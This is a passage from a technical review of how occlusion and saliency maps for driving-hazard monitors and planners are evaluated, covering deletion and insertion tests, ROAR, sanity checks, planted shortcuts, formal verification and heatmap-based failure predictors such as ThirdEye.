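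The same problem affects the original comparison. RISE dims hidden pixels to zero, and the deletion test also sets deleted pixels to zero. If the sliding window used grey, as Zeiler and Fergus's did, the deletion test gave RISE an advantage. RISE also won the insertion test, which uses blur, so the shared fill can't explain its whole lead, though its smooth maps may have helped on that test.

A developer can reduce the circularity by testing each map with fills that she didn't use to make it. If she made the map with grey patches, she could run the deletion test once with blur and once with inpainting, and report both results. If the map beats the controls only when the fill is grey, it describes how the monitor responds to grey patches.

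### Recent benchmarks

The closest current benchmark tests driving planners rather than monitors. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 samples from nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings made with six cameras. They hid groups of pixels and measured how far the planned path moved, instead of how far a class probability fell. They compared RISE with EAGLE, a slow search that adds one region at a time, and with their own faster search, which ranks large groups of regions before the regions inside them. All the methods used the same regions and masking. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

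| Planner | RISE | Yang and colleagues' search | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.228 | 0.559 | 0.662 |
| UniAD | 0.395 | 0.622 | 0.723 |
| GenAD | 0.342 | 0.669 | 0.754 |

The gaps are large, but the searches have a built-in advantage because insertion and deletion measure nearly the same things that the searches optimize. The searches choose regions that keep the planned path close to the original when only those regions are visible, and that move it far away when they are hidden. The results therefore show that the searches work as designed, but not necessarily that they describe the planner better in general. The searches are also slow. For UniAD, one map took about 21 minutes with the faster search, 26 minutes with RISE and 106 minutes with EAGLE.

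Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a second network, Ra-NEM, to produce maps with the best possible insertion and deletion scores. On 1,000 everyday photographs and four general classifiers, Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 for insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. On VGG16, however, it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. Ra-NEM takes about 4 milliseconds per map, compared with 13 seconds for RISE. But it predicts the map instead of measuring it, and Møller and colleagues report that it sometimes highlights the wrong area.

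Repeating the test on one of the networks with different fills did not change the order of the methods. Ra-NEM led RISE by 0.466 to 0.267 when hidden pixels were set to zero, but only by 0.261 to 0.198 with blur. The unchanged order is reassuring, but Ra-NEM had seen all three test fills (zero, blur and random noise) during training.

They also hid pixels in the order given by each map until the predicted class changed, which is closer to flipping a monitor's verdict. For ResNet50, they had to hide 24 per cent of the image with RISE and 17 per cent with Ra-NEM. For ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the figures were 44 and 21 per cent. A developer could run the same test on a monitor, hiding pixels until its output crosses the verdict threshold, but hiding as much as 44 per cent of a frame may change the verdict for reasons unrelated to the map.

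*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) includes ordinary occlusion maps in a benchmark on three sets of satellite and aerial images. Occlusion had the best average, 0.73, on faithfulness estimate, a metric that compares the map's values with how much the score falls when the program removes those parts of the image. Occlusion maps are made in almost the same way, so a high value is expected. On a second removal test, Grad-CAM and another gradient-based method had the best average. Occlusion also did worse on a measure of how stable the map is when the image changes slightly. These images are very different from a road seen through a windscreen, and none of these benchmarks tests a sliding-window map of a driving monitor.

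### Removing pixels and retraining

A low deletion score can also occur because the damaged images are unlike those the monitor was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in everyday photographs with the average colour. A ResNet50 trained on intact photographs classified only 0.5 per cent of the damaged ones correctly. A new ResNet50 trained and tested on photographs damaged in the same way classified 63.5 per cent correctly, compared with 76.7 per cent for a network trained and tested on intact photographs. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the first network failed mainly because they were unfamiliar to it.

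In the ROAR (remove and retrain) test, researchers make a map for every training and test image, then replace the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels that are brightest on the map with the average colour. They train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five at each level because training results vary, and measure their accuracy. A map method passes if accuracy falls faster than it does after random removal.

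Hooker and colleagues tried ROAR on ResNet50 with three sets of photographs. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal or a filter that marks edges. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients of 15 noisy copies of each image, did much better. All the methods they tested use gradients, so the results don't show how occlusion maps would do.

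They also checked the test on artificial data, where they knew that only four of the 16 features carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed three quarters of the features and began removing the informative ones.

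Retraining creates a different problem if a driving monitor relies on cranes but braking cars would predict the labels just as well. A faithful map would be bright on the cranes, so the developer would remove them from every frame and train a new monitor. The new monitor would learn to use the braking cars and be just as accurate, so ROAR would give the map a poor result even though the map correctly showed what the original monitor relied on. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model and that redundant features can delay the fall in accuracy. They recommend testing several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop.

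ROAR can also give a map a better score for being blurry. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used ROAR on small everyday images. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation, which works by masking as occlusion does, did slightly better than the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that this was because those two methods produce smooth maps. When they smoothed the maps from their own method, it did about as well. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later reported a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD. Averaging over overlapping windows also blurs an occlusion map, so a developer who uses ROAR should include a random map blurred to the same degree as a control.

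The test also takes a lot of computation. Testing one way of making maps at five removal levels, with five networks per level, requires 25 training runs. At 8.5 seconds per map, making the maps for 50,000 training frames alone would take about five days on one processor.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

Another test takes much less computation and checks whether the map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. After each step, they made a new map of the same image and compared it with the original map. One of their measures was the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

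In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can't have learned a real connection between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The tests covered a large classifier of everyday photographs and small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

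Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Maps from Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several layers, but their correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once when the signs of the values were included. An engineer judging by eye, or using a map of absolute values, could have mistaken the randomised network's map for a good one.

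Adebayo and colleagues tested only gradient methods, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) later applied both tests to object detectors. More recently, Møller and colleagues provided some evidence for masking methods by comparing maps before and after randomising the weights of general classifiers. For RISE, the average correlation between the two maps was −0.017 on 100 images, close to the ideal of zero.

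An occlusion map should usually pass a test that randomises the monitor's weights, because every value in the map comes from the network's own output. With random weights, a monitor may give almost the same score whichever part of the scene the developer hides, so the map should be nearly flat on a fixed colour scale. It can still have some similarity to the trained monitor's map, since even a random network may react more to a patch over a high-contrast car than to one over plain road.

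Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. A map whose pixels were scrambled using the network's weights as a random seed would pass, because it would change completely whenever the weights changed, but it would explain nothing. An occlusion map distorted by a bad fill would also pass. The test is therefore best for catching software errors, such as a tool that maps the wrong output or loads the wrong weights.

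### Planting a shortcut

None of these tests compares the map with a known answer about what the monitor relies on. A developer can create one by training a monitor to rely on a feature she chose. The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

In a simulator, a tester places a small blue sign on the right verge in 90 per cent of the critical training scenes and 10 per cent of the safe ones. If the two classes are equally common, a monitor that used only the sign would be right 90 per cent of the time, so training should strongly favour using it. The tester also trains a comparison monitor on the same scenes, but with the sign in half of each class. The sign then appears just as often overall but doesn't help predict the label.

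To check whether the first monitor relies on the sign, the tester renders each test scene with and without the sign, and also moves the sign from critical scenes into safe ones. This test is needed because the sign's presence in the training data doesn't prove that the monitor relies on it.

| Monitor | Test scenes | Mean score without the sign | Mean score with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the shortcut | Safe | 0.10 | 0.62 |
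| Trained with the shortcut | Critical | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Comparison | Safe | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Comparison | Critical | 0.90 | 0.90 |

These results would confirm the shortcut. She should also move the sign to the left verge and to different distances. If the score rises only when the sign is in its usual place, the monitor may be responding to any bright object there.

She can then make the occlusion maps and compare them with the true effect of the sign in each frame,

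$$E = f(x_{\text{with sign}}) - f(x_{\text{without sign}}).$$

The simulator draws whatever is behind the sign, so $E$ doesn't depend on a fill. She can measure the other objects' true effects by removing them in the same way. Before looking at the maps, she sets a pass mark. For example, the sign should be the brightest object in at least 90 per cent of the frames where its true effect is largest. For the comparison monitor, it should exceed the noise floor in no more than 5 per cent of frames. With 200 independent frames, a measured rate of 90 per cent is accurate to about 4 percentage points.

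Choosing frames by the sign's true effect matters because, in some critical scenes, a braking car may keep the score high even without the sign. A dark spot over the sign is then correct. The comparison monitor reveals the opposite error, where a map is bright over any sign because the patch itself changes the score.

The test also helps the developer choose the window size and fill. With the camera described earlier, a sign 0.6 metres wide and 20 metres away appears about 17 pixels wide. The developer can try windows of 20, 40 and 80 pixels with several fills, keep the combination whose map best matches the true effects, and confirm it on new scenes.

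A sign is an easy test, however, because a single window can cover it completely. The developer should repeat the test with a shortcut spread over the whole frame, such as a slight yellow tint in most critical scenes. Hiding one window would leave the tint everywhere else, so the map would probably be dark even if the monitor relied heavily on the tint. A good result with the sign is evidence only about shortcuts of similar size and contrast.

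### Proving that no mask changes the answer

An occlusion map tests a limited number of masks. In formal verification, a program tries to prove a statement about every mask within stated limits. *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) does this for image classifiers. It defines a network as robust on an image if no rectangle of a given size, wherever it is placed, can change the predicted class. This includes positions between pixels, which a sliding window never tests. In one example, a network classifies a 70 km/h speed limit sign as 30 km/h after a 5-by-5-pixel patch is changed.

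The method turns the mask into a small neural network that takes the rectangle's position, size and colours as inputs and outputs the masked image. Guo and colleagues connect this network to the classifier's input and pass the combined network to Marabou, a program that solves systems of logical and arithmetic constraints. Marabou searches for a mask that gives another class the highest output. If it finds one, the developer gets a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the classifier is robust on that image. To save time, OccRob splits the possible positions into smaller areas and first tries the classes that the classifier ranks highest after the correct one.

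The program handles two kinds of mask. The first paints the whole rectangle one colour, as in most occlusion maps. The second lets each pixel in the rectangle change by up to a limit $\epsilon$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, a white pixel can darken no further than 0.6, so this mask changes the content but may not hide it.

On a network for handwritten digits, 2 of 30 images failed with a mask of 2 by 2 pixels and $\epsilon = 0.05$, and 22 failed with a mask of 5 by 5 pixels and $\epsilon = 0.4$. On a network for traffic signs, failures rose from 8 to 19 out of 21 images. Proving robustness on a digit took two to six minutes on average, while finding a counterexample took less than two. At the hardest setting, about 7 per cent of the smaller problems passed to Marabou for the digit network reached the 60-second time limit.

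These networks contained only 70 to 1,300 ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero, and every unit in a layer was connected to every unit in the next. A ResNet50 like the one in Kuhn's takeover monitor computes millions of such values for each image. Guo and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly as networks grow. Their results come from digits and cropped traffic signs, and extending the method to a camera monitor would require far more computation.

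Even if a monitor could be proved robust to a mask at every position, the proof wouldn't show which regions affect the score or by how much. If an occlusion map contains even one verdict flip, the monitor isn't robust to that mask, and no verification is needed. If the map contains none, a flip could still occur between the tested positions, and only a proof could rule that out.

Robustness to occlusion isn't always desirable in a monitor. A small patch of dirt on the lens shouldn't cancel an alarm, so a proof that no such patch can would be useful. But if a mask is large enough to hide the only hazard, a change of verdict may be reasonable. A monitor that called every frame critical would pass a robustness test on every critical frame, whatever the size of the mask.

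## Using the maps in development and while driving

Once a developer has tested her maps on planted shortcuts, she can use the maps to find out why the monitor makes mistakes and whether a fix has worked. Some researchers have also fed heatmaps to a monitor during driving to predict when the driving model will fail.

### Tracing false alarms to a shortcut

The developer starts by collecting the monitor's errors. Reviewers can easily find false alarms by going through the recorded alarms and marking those where they see no danger. To find missed hazards, she needs the separate list of hazards described earlier. She should sample both kinds of error at random from many drives, and add correctly judged safe frames from the same drives for comparison.

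Suppose a developer finds a crane in 60 of 150 false alarms but in only 12 of 150 safe frames. These counts alone don't show that the monitor responds to cranes, because striped barriers and parked lorries also appear at building sites. She therefore makes occlusion maps of the false alarms and removes the objects in the brightest regions one at a time. If removing the crane has the largest effect in 46 of the 60 frames, it is worth testing whether cranes cause the false alarms.

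Sorting hundreds of maps by eye is slow, but software can do some of the sorting. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) describes a method by Fahmy and colleagues that groups similar heatmaps to find the kinds of image on which a network fails, then uses those images to retrain it. The network estimated where a driver was looking, so it was neither a monitor nor a driving model.

The developer should write down what her hypothesis predicts before testing it. If the monitor treats cranes as a sign of danger, removing them from recordings she hasn't looked at yet should prevent false alarms, and adding a crane to a quiet street should raise the score, while adding a lamp post of the same height should not. If the lamp post also raises it, the monitor probably responds to tall, thin objects in general, and adding more pictures of cranes to the training data won't be enough to fix it.

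### Changing the data and retraining

If the tests confirm the shortcut, the developer changes the training data so that cranes no longer help to predict the label. Suppose she has 8,000 critical frames, of which 960 (12 per cent) show a crane, and 8,000 safe frames, of which 160 (2 per cent) do. To reach 12 per cent in both classes, she needs $n$ more safe frames with cranes, where

$$\frac{160+n}{8000+n} = 0.12,$$

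which gives $n \approx 909$. If she added many more than that, cranes would become a sign of safety, and the monitor might miss a real hazard next to a building site.

Recordings of quiet building sites are the best source for these frames. If she pastes cranes into existing frames instead, she should edit critical frames as well as safe ones. Otherwise the monitor could learn to treat traces of editing as a sign of a safe scene, just as it could with holes that appear only in safe scenes.

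She then retrains the monitor and tests it on new drives. Two networks trained on the same data can make different mistakes, so she should also retrain on the old data to see how much the errors change by chance. The table gives invented results for the original monitor and three possible outcomes of retraining. The test set is 100 hours of new recordings with 400 known hazards.

| Monitor | Frames with a crane where removing it lowers the score | False alarms at building sites | False alarms elsewhere | Missed hazards |
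|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31% | 24 | 40 | 36 |
| Outcome A | 4% | 23 | 41 | 37 |
| Outcome B | 5% | 8 | 39 | 35 |
| Outcome C | 5% | 8 | 38 | 56 |

In outcome A, the maps look much better because the crane is now dark in nearly every frame, but the monitor makes as many errors as before. It may have switched to relying on the striped barriers at the same sites. Passengers would notice no difference, and a developer who checked only the maps would wrongly think she had solved the problem. Among Nexar's collision monitors, too, better-placed heatmaps were associated with more false alarms.

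She wants outcome B. In outcome C, the monitor has fewer false alarms but misses 20 more hazards, perhaps because it now raises alarms less readily in general. To compare this monitor fairly with the original, she should lower its threshold until both miss the same number of hazards, then count the false alarms again.

The error counts could also fall while the crane stays bright on the maps. The extra data may have helped in some other way, or the new drives may have passed few building sites. In either case, the monitor still relies on the shortcut and could raise false alarms in a city with more construction.

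After outcome A, the developer would map the remaining false alarms and form a new hypothesis about the barriers. She needs new recordings for each round, because once she has used a test set to guide several rounds of changes, it no longer shows how well the monitor will work on new roads.

### Predicting steering errors from heatmaps

A monitor can also use a heatmap as an input while the car is driving. The heatmap adds information about how the driving model responds to the scene, which the camera image alone doesn't show. If a steering model that normally responds to lane markings starts responding to trees, it may be about to make a mistake.

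Two studies, from 2019 and 2022, tried using maps while driving. Both mapped the driving model rather than the monitor, and neither made its maps by hiding patches. An occlusion map that needs hundreds of runs per frame would be too slow to use while driving.

The earlier study, which Kuhn describes, is *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* by Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019). They trained PilotNet, a small network that predicts the steering angle from front-camera images, on 54,000 greyscale frames. For each frame, they made a heatmap with VisualBackProp, which averages the features in each convolutional layer and multiplies these averages together from the last layer back to the first. They then trained a second network of the same design to predict PilotNet's steering error from the heatmap alone.

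The researchers deliberately made the heatmaps with a poorly trained PilotNet, because a very accurate one would have made too few errors to learn from. The second network started from PilotNet's convolutional layers instead of random weights. For comparison, they trained an error predictor on the camera images.

The table shows the share of steering errors above 5 degrees that each version detected.

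| Steering angle | From heatmaps | From camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The heatmaps helped most on gentle curves and made no difference in the sharpest turns, where PilotNet itself did badly. Mohseni and colleagues call the results preliminary, and they don't report how often each version raised a false alarm, so the comparison is hard to interpret. A monitor that flagged 42 per cent of frames at random would also detect about 42 per cent of the errors, so the heatmap version may have detected more errors only because it flagged more frames.

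### ThirdEye's confidence scores

Stocco and colleagues tested a similar idea on more failures and did measure false alarms. They had DAVE-2, a steering network from Nvidia, drive laps in the Udacity simulator. They made the heatmaps with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from 20 copies of the image, each with random noise added. Their monitor, ThirdEye, gives each map a single score, which is either its average brightness, its average change since the previous map, or the error of an autoencoder. The autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and rebuild maps from normal driving, so it rebuilds unusual maps poorly.

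ThirdEye raises an alarm if the highest value within one second exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5 per cent of normal driving would trigger an alarm. They compared ThirdEye with SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that applies an autoencoder to the camera images and therefore reacts to unusual scenes.

The test included 349 failures, in which the car left the road. About a third happened in darkness, rain, snow or fog that DAVE-2 had not seen in training. The rest happened in normal sunny weather, with versions of DAVE-2 that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example with wrong training labels. In the table, recall is the share of failures that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. ThirdEye's figures are for the change between maps, one of its two best settings.

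| Cause of failure | ThirdEye recall | SelfOracle recall | ThirdEye precision | SelfOracle precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather and darkness | 100% | 87% | 30% | 23% |
| Milder weather | 96% | 98% | 34% | 23% |
| Damaged driving models | 100% | 74% | 69% | 48% |
| Average | 99% | 86% | 44% | 31% |

ThirdEye did nearly as well three seconds before a failure as one second before. But on average more than half of its alarms were false, and in bad weather about two thirds were. Stocco and colleagues also report an F3 score, which combines recall and precision but gives recall much more weight. ThirdEye averaged 85 per cent and SelfOracle 57. SelfOracle's average includes a score of 33 for severe weather, although its recall and precision in the table would give about 68. Very uneven results across conditions could produce this gap, but the paper doesn't explain it, so the separate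 recall and precision figures are safer to compare.

The largest gain in recall was on the damaged models. A plausible reason is that SelfOracle uses only the camera images, which look normal until the car leaves the road. But the researchers set ThirdEye's threshold using maps from the undamaged DAVE-2, so ThirdEye may instead have reacted because the maps came from a different network, whether or not that network was about to fail.

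It is also unclear how much the location of the bright regions contributed. As printed, the change score for a map $h_t$ with $N$ values is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\big[h_t(p) - h_{t-1}(p)\big] = \bar{h}_t - \bar{h}_{t-1},$$

where $\bar{h}_t$ is the map's average. If a bright spot moves from the lane markings to the trees and keeps its brightness, the positive and negative differences cancel and the score stays at zero. The score then measures only how much the steering angle's overall sensitivity to small pixel changes has risen or fallen. The autoencoder's score does depend on location, and it reached the same average F3 of 85 per cent, with a recall of 95 per cent.

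Stocco and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few driving models, one simulator and one way of making maps. Leaving the road is also a different kind of failure from hitting a braking car, so ThirdEye's results provide little evidence about monitors for traffic hazards.

### Finding the conditions in which perception fails

A heatmap of one frame can't show that errors cluster at night, because the darkness covers the whole frame. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* addresses this with a monitor that sorts photographs into groups by weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and similar properties. For each group, the monitor learns a rule that predicts whether an object detector will miss an object. It doesn't assess how dangerous the scene is.

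The monitor formed ten groups from a set of real driving photographs and marked two as unreliable: city streets on clear nights and city streets on overcast days, each with particular values for brightness, contrast and clearness. An engineer could use these descriptions to choose which recordings to collect next, or to stop the system from operating in those conditions. But each group's values come from one representative photograph, so they don't show exactly where conditions become unreliable.

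The rules were much less useful as an alarm. When the researchers counted only misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.0, so it prevented none of them. Even a monitor that raised alarms at random gained slightly more (0.0015). The rule-based monitor did raise far fewer needless alarms, with an availability cost of 0.03 compared with 0.39 to 0.77 for the others. These figures contradict the claim in the abstract that the monitor increases safety more than existing monitors do. According to the paper, there was little safety to gain because the test covered only conditions in which the detector was already supposed to be reliable.

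### Separating road users, the car's own plan and the map

When an occlusion map is dark, an engineer may want to know whether the alarm came from the car's own motion or plan. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can help answer this. The monitor reads a driving model's internal signals in three groups, for other road users, the ego vehicle and the road map. It gives each signal a risk value and combines the values into one score, with the highest values counting most. The researchers trained it in the CARLA simulator to predict collisions, missed red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route within the next two seconds.

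For the driving model DriveTransformer, the monitor's AUROC was 0.833, compared with 0.715 for the best of three other monitors. But with the false positive rate limited to 5 per cent of frames, it warned of about as many failures as the other monitor (49.7 per cent compared with 50.5 per cent), though slightly earlier on average.

Liang and colleagues then deleted one group of signals at a time, much as an occlusion map hides one region at a time. On new routes, the full monitor warned of 68.1 per cent of failures. This fell to 41.1 per cent without the ego vehicle's signals, 63.1 per cent without the other road users and 67.4 per cent without the map. The car's own state and plan were also highly informative in the audit of VAD.

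Other road users may matter more than this result suggests. DriveTransformer exchanges information between the three groups before the monitor reads them, so the ego vehicle's signals may already reflect a car that is braking ahead. Liang and colleagues consider the separate risk values useful for diagnosis but warn that the values don't show what caused a failure.

### Finding and switching off learned features

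A map that is bright over the car ahead doesn't show which learned feature the model uses there or which decisions that feature affects. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) looked for such features in driving models that score many possible paths and choose the best one. They used a sparse autoencoder, which describes each internal state of the model as a combination of a few features from a learned list. For the model GTRS, the list had 256 features, and at most 64 could be active at once. To work out what a feature represented, they looked at the scenes that activated it most strongly.

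One feature that responded to a car close ahead also affected the model's score for obeying traffic lights. A stopped car often means a red light, so this shortcut works most of the time. An occlusion map of the traffic-light score might be bright over the car ahead, but an engineer couldn't tell from the map alone whether the same feature also affects the model's other scores.

Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three features that appeared to be harmful, without retraining the model. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. Adding the autoencoder had made the model slightly worse, so the fairer comparison is with the original model's score of 0.524. The model had fewer collisions and stayed on the road more often, but its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538 because it drove more cautiously. The researchers don't say what the three features represent, so it's unclear which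 mistake switching them off corrected.

They also made heatmaps of individual features, which they say can mislead for several reasons. A feature may represent lighting, weather or the layout of the whole scene, none of which has a single location in the image. It may also depend mainly on the car's speed. In GTRS, the network's structure also produced bright areas near the centre of the image that could hide the real signal.

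Another of their tests resembles occlusion on a much larger scale. They removed the whole rear camera image from the input to a second model, iPad, and its feature activations didn't change, so the model probably didn't use that camera. The test needed only one extra run.

### Do explanations help people?

A map is useful to an engineer only if she draws the right conclusion from it. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) tested this for explanations in words. Their system, CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), is a module inside a self-driving car's planner. It identifies concepts such as "close to cyclist", which the rest of the planner must use to choose a path.

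MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a case from private-track tests in which the car kept stopping for a cyclist. The safety driver assumed that the planner had detected the cyclist, but CW-Net's explanations showed that it hadn't. The planner had chosen a path that would have hit him, and a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car. Knowing this, the driver could slow down or take over earlier. An occlusion map of the planner's output would probably have been dark over the cyclist, which could have led an engineer to the same conclusion.

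In larger online studies with driving scenes recorded in Las Vegas, the explanations also significantly improved non-experts' predictions of what the car would do, MIT AeroAstro reports. Even with better predictions, a driver still has to react in time to prevent an accident.

The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples so that it would identify concepts accurately in many settings. Because the planner has to use the concepts that CW-Net names, even a wrong concept can explain the car's behaviour correctly. For example, if CW-Net mistakes a litter bin for a cyclist and the planner brakes as a result, "close to cyclist" still correctly explains why the car braked.

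These results can't be applied directly to heatmaps, because CW-Net names the concept, whereas someone reading a heatmap has to guess it. A team could test whether the maps help by showing its engineers alarms from the monitor and asking whether the verdict would change if a certain object disappeared. One group would see the correct occlusion map, another a map from a different frame, and a third only the image. The team would then remove each object and compare the engineers' answers with the monitor's verdicts. If engineers were right 70 per cent of the time with the correct maps and 68 per cent with the wrong ones, the maps would barely help them understand the monitor.
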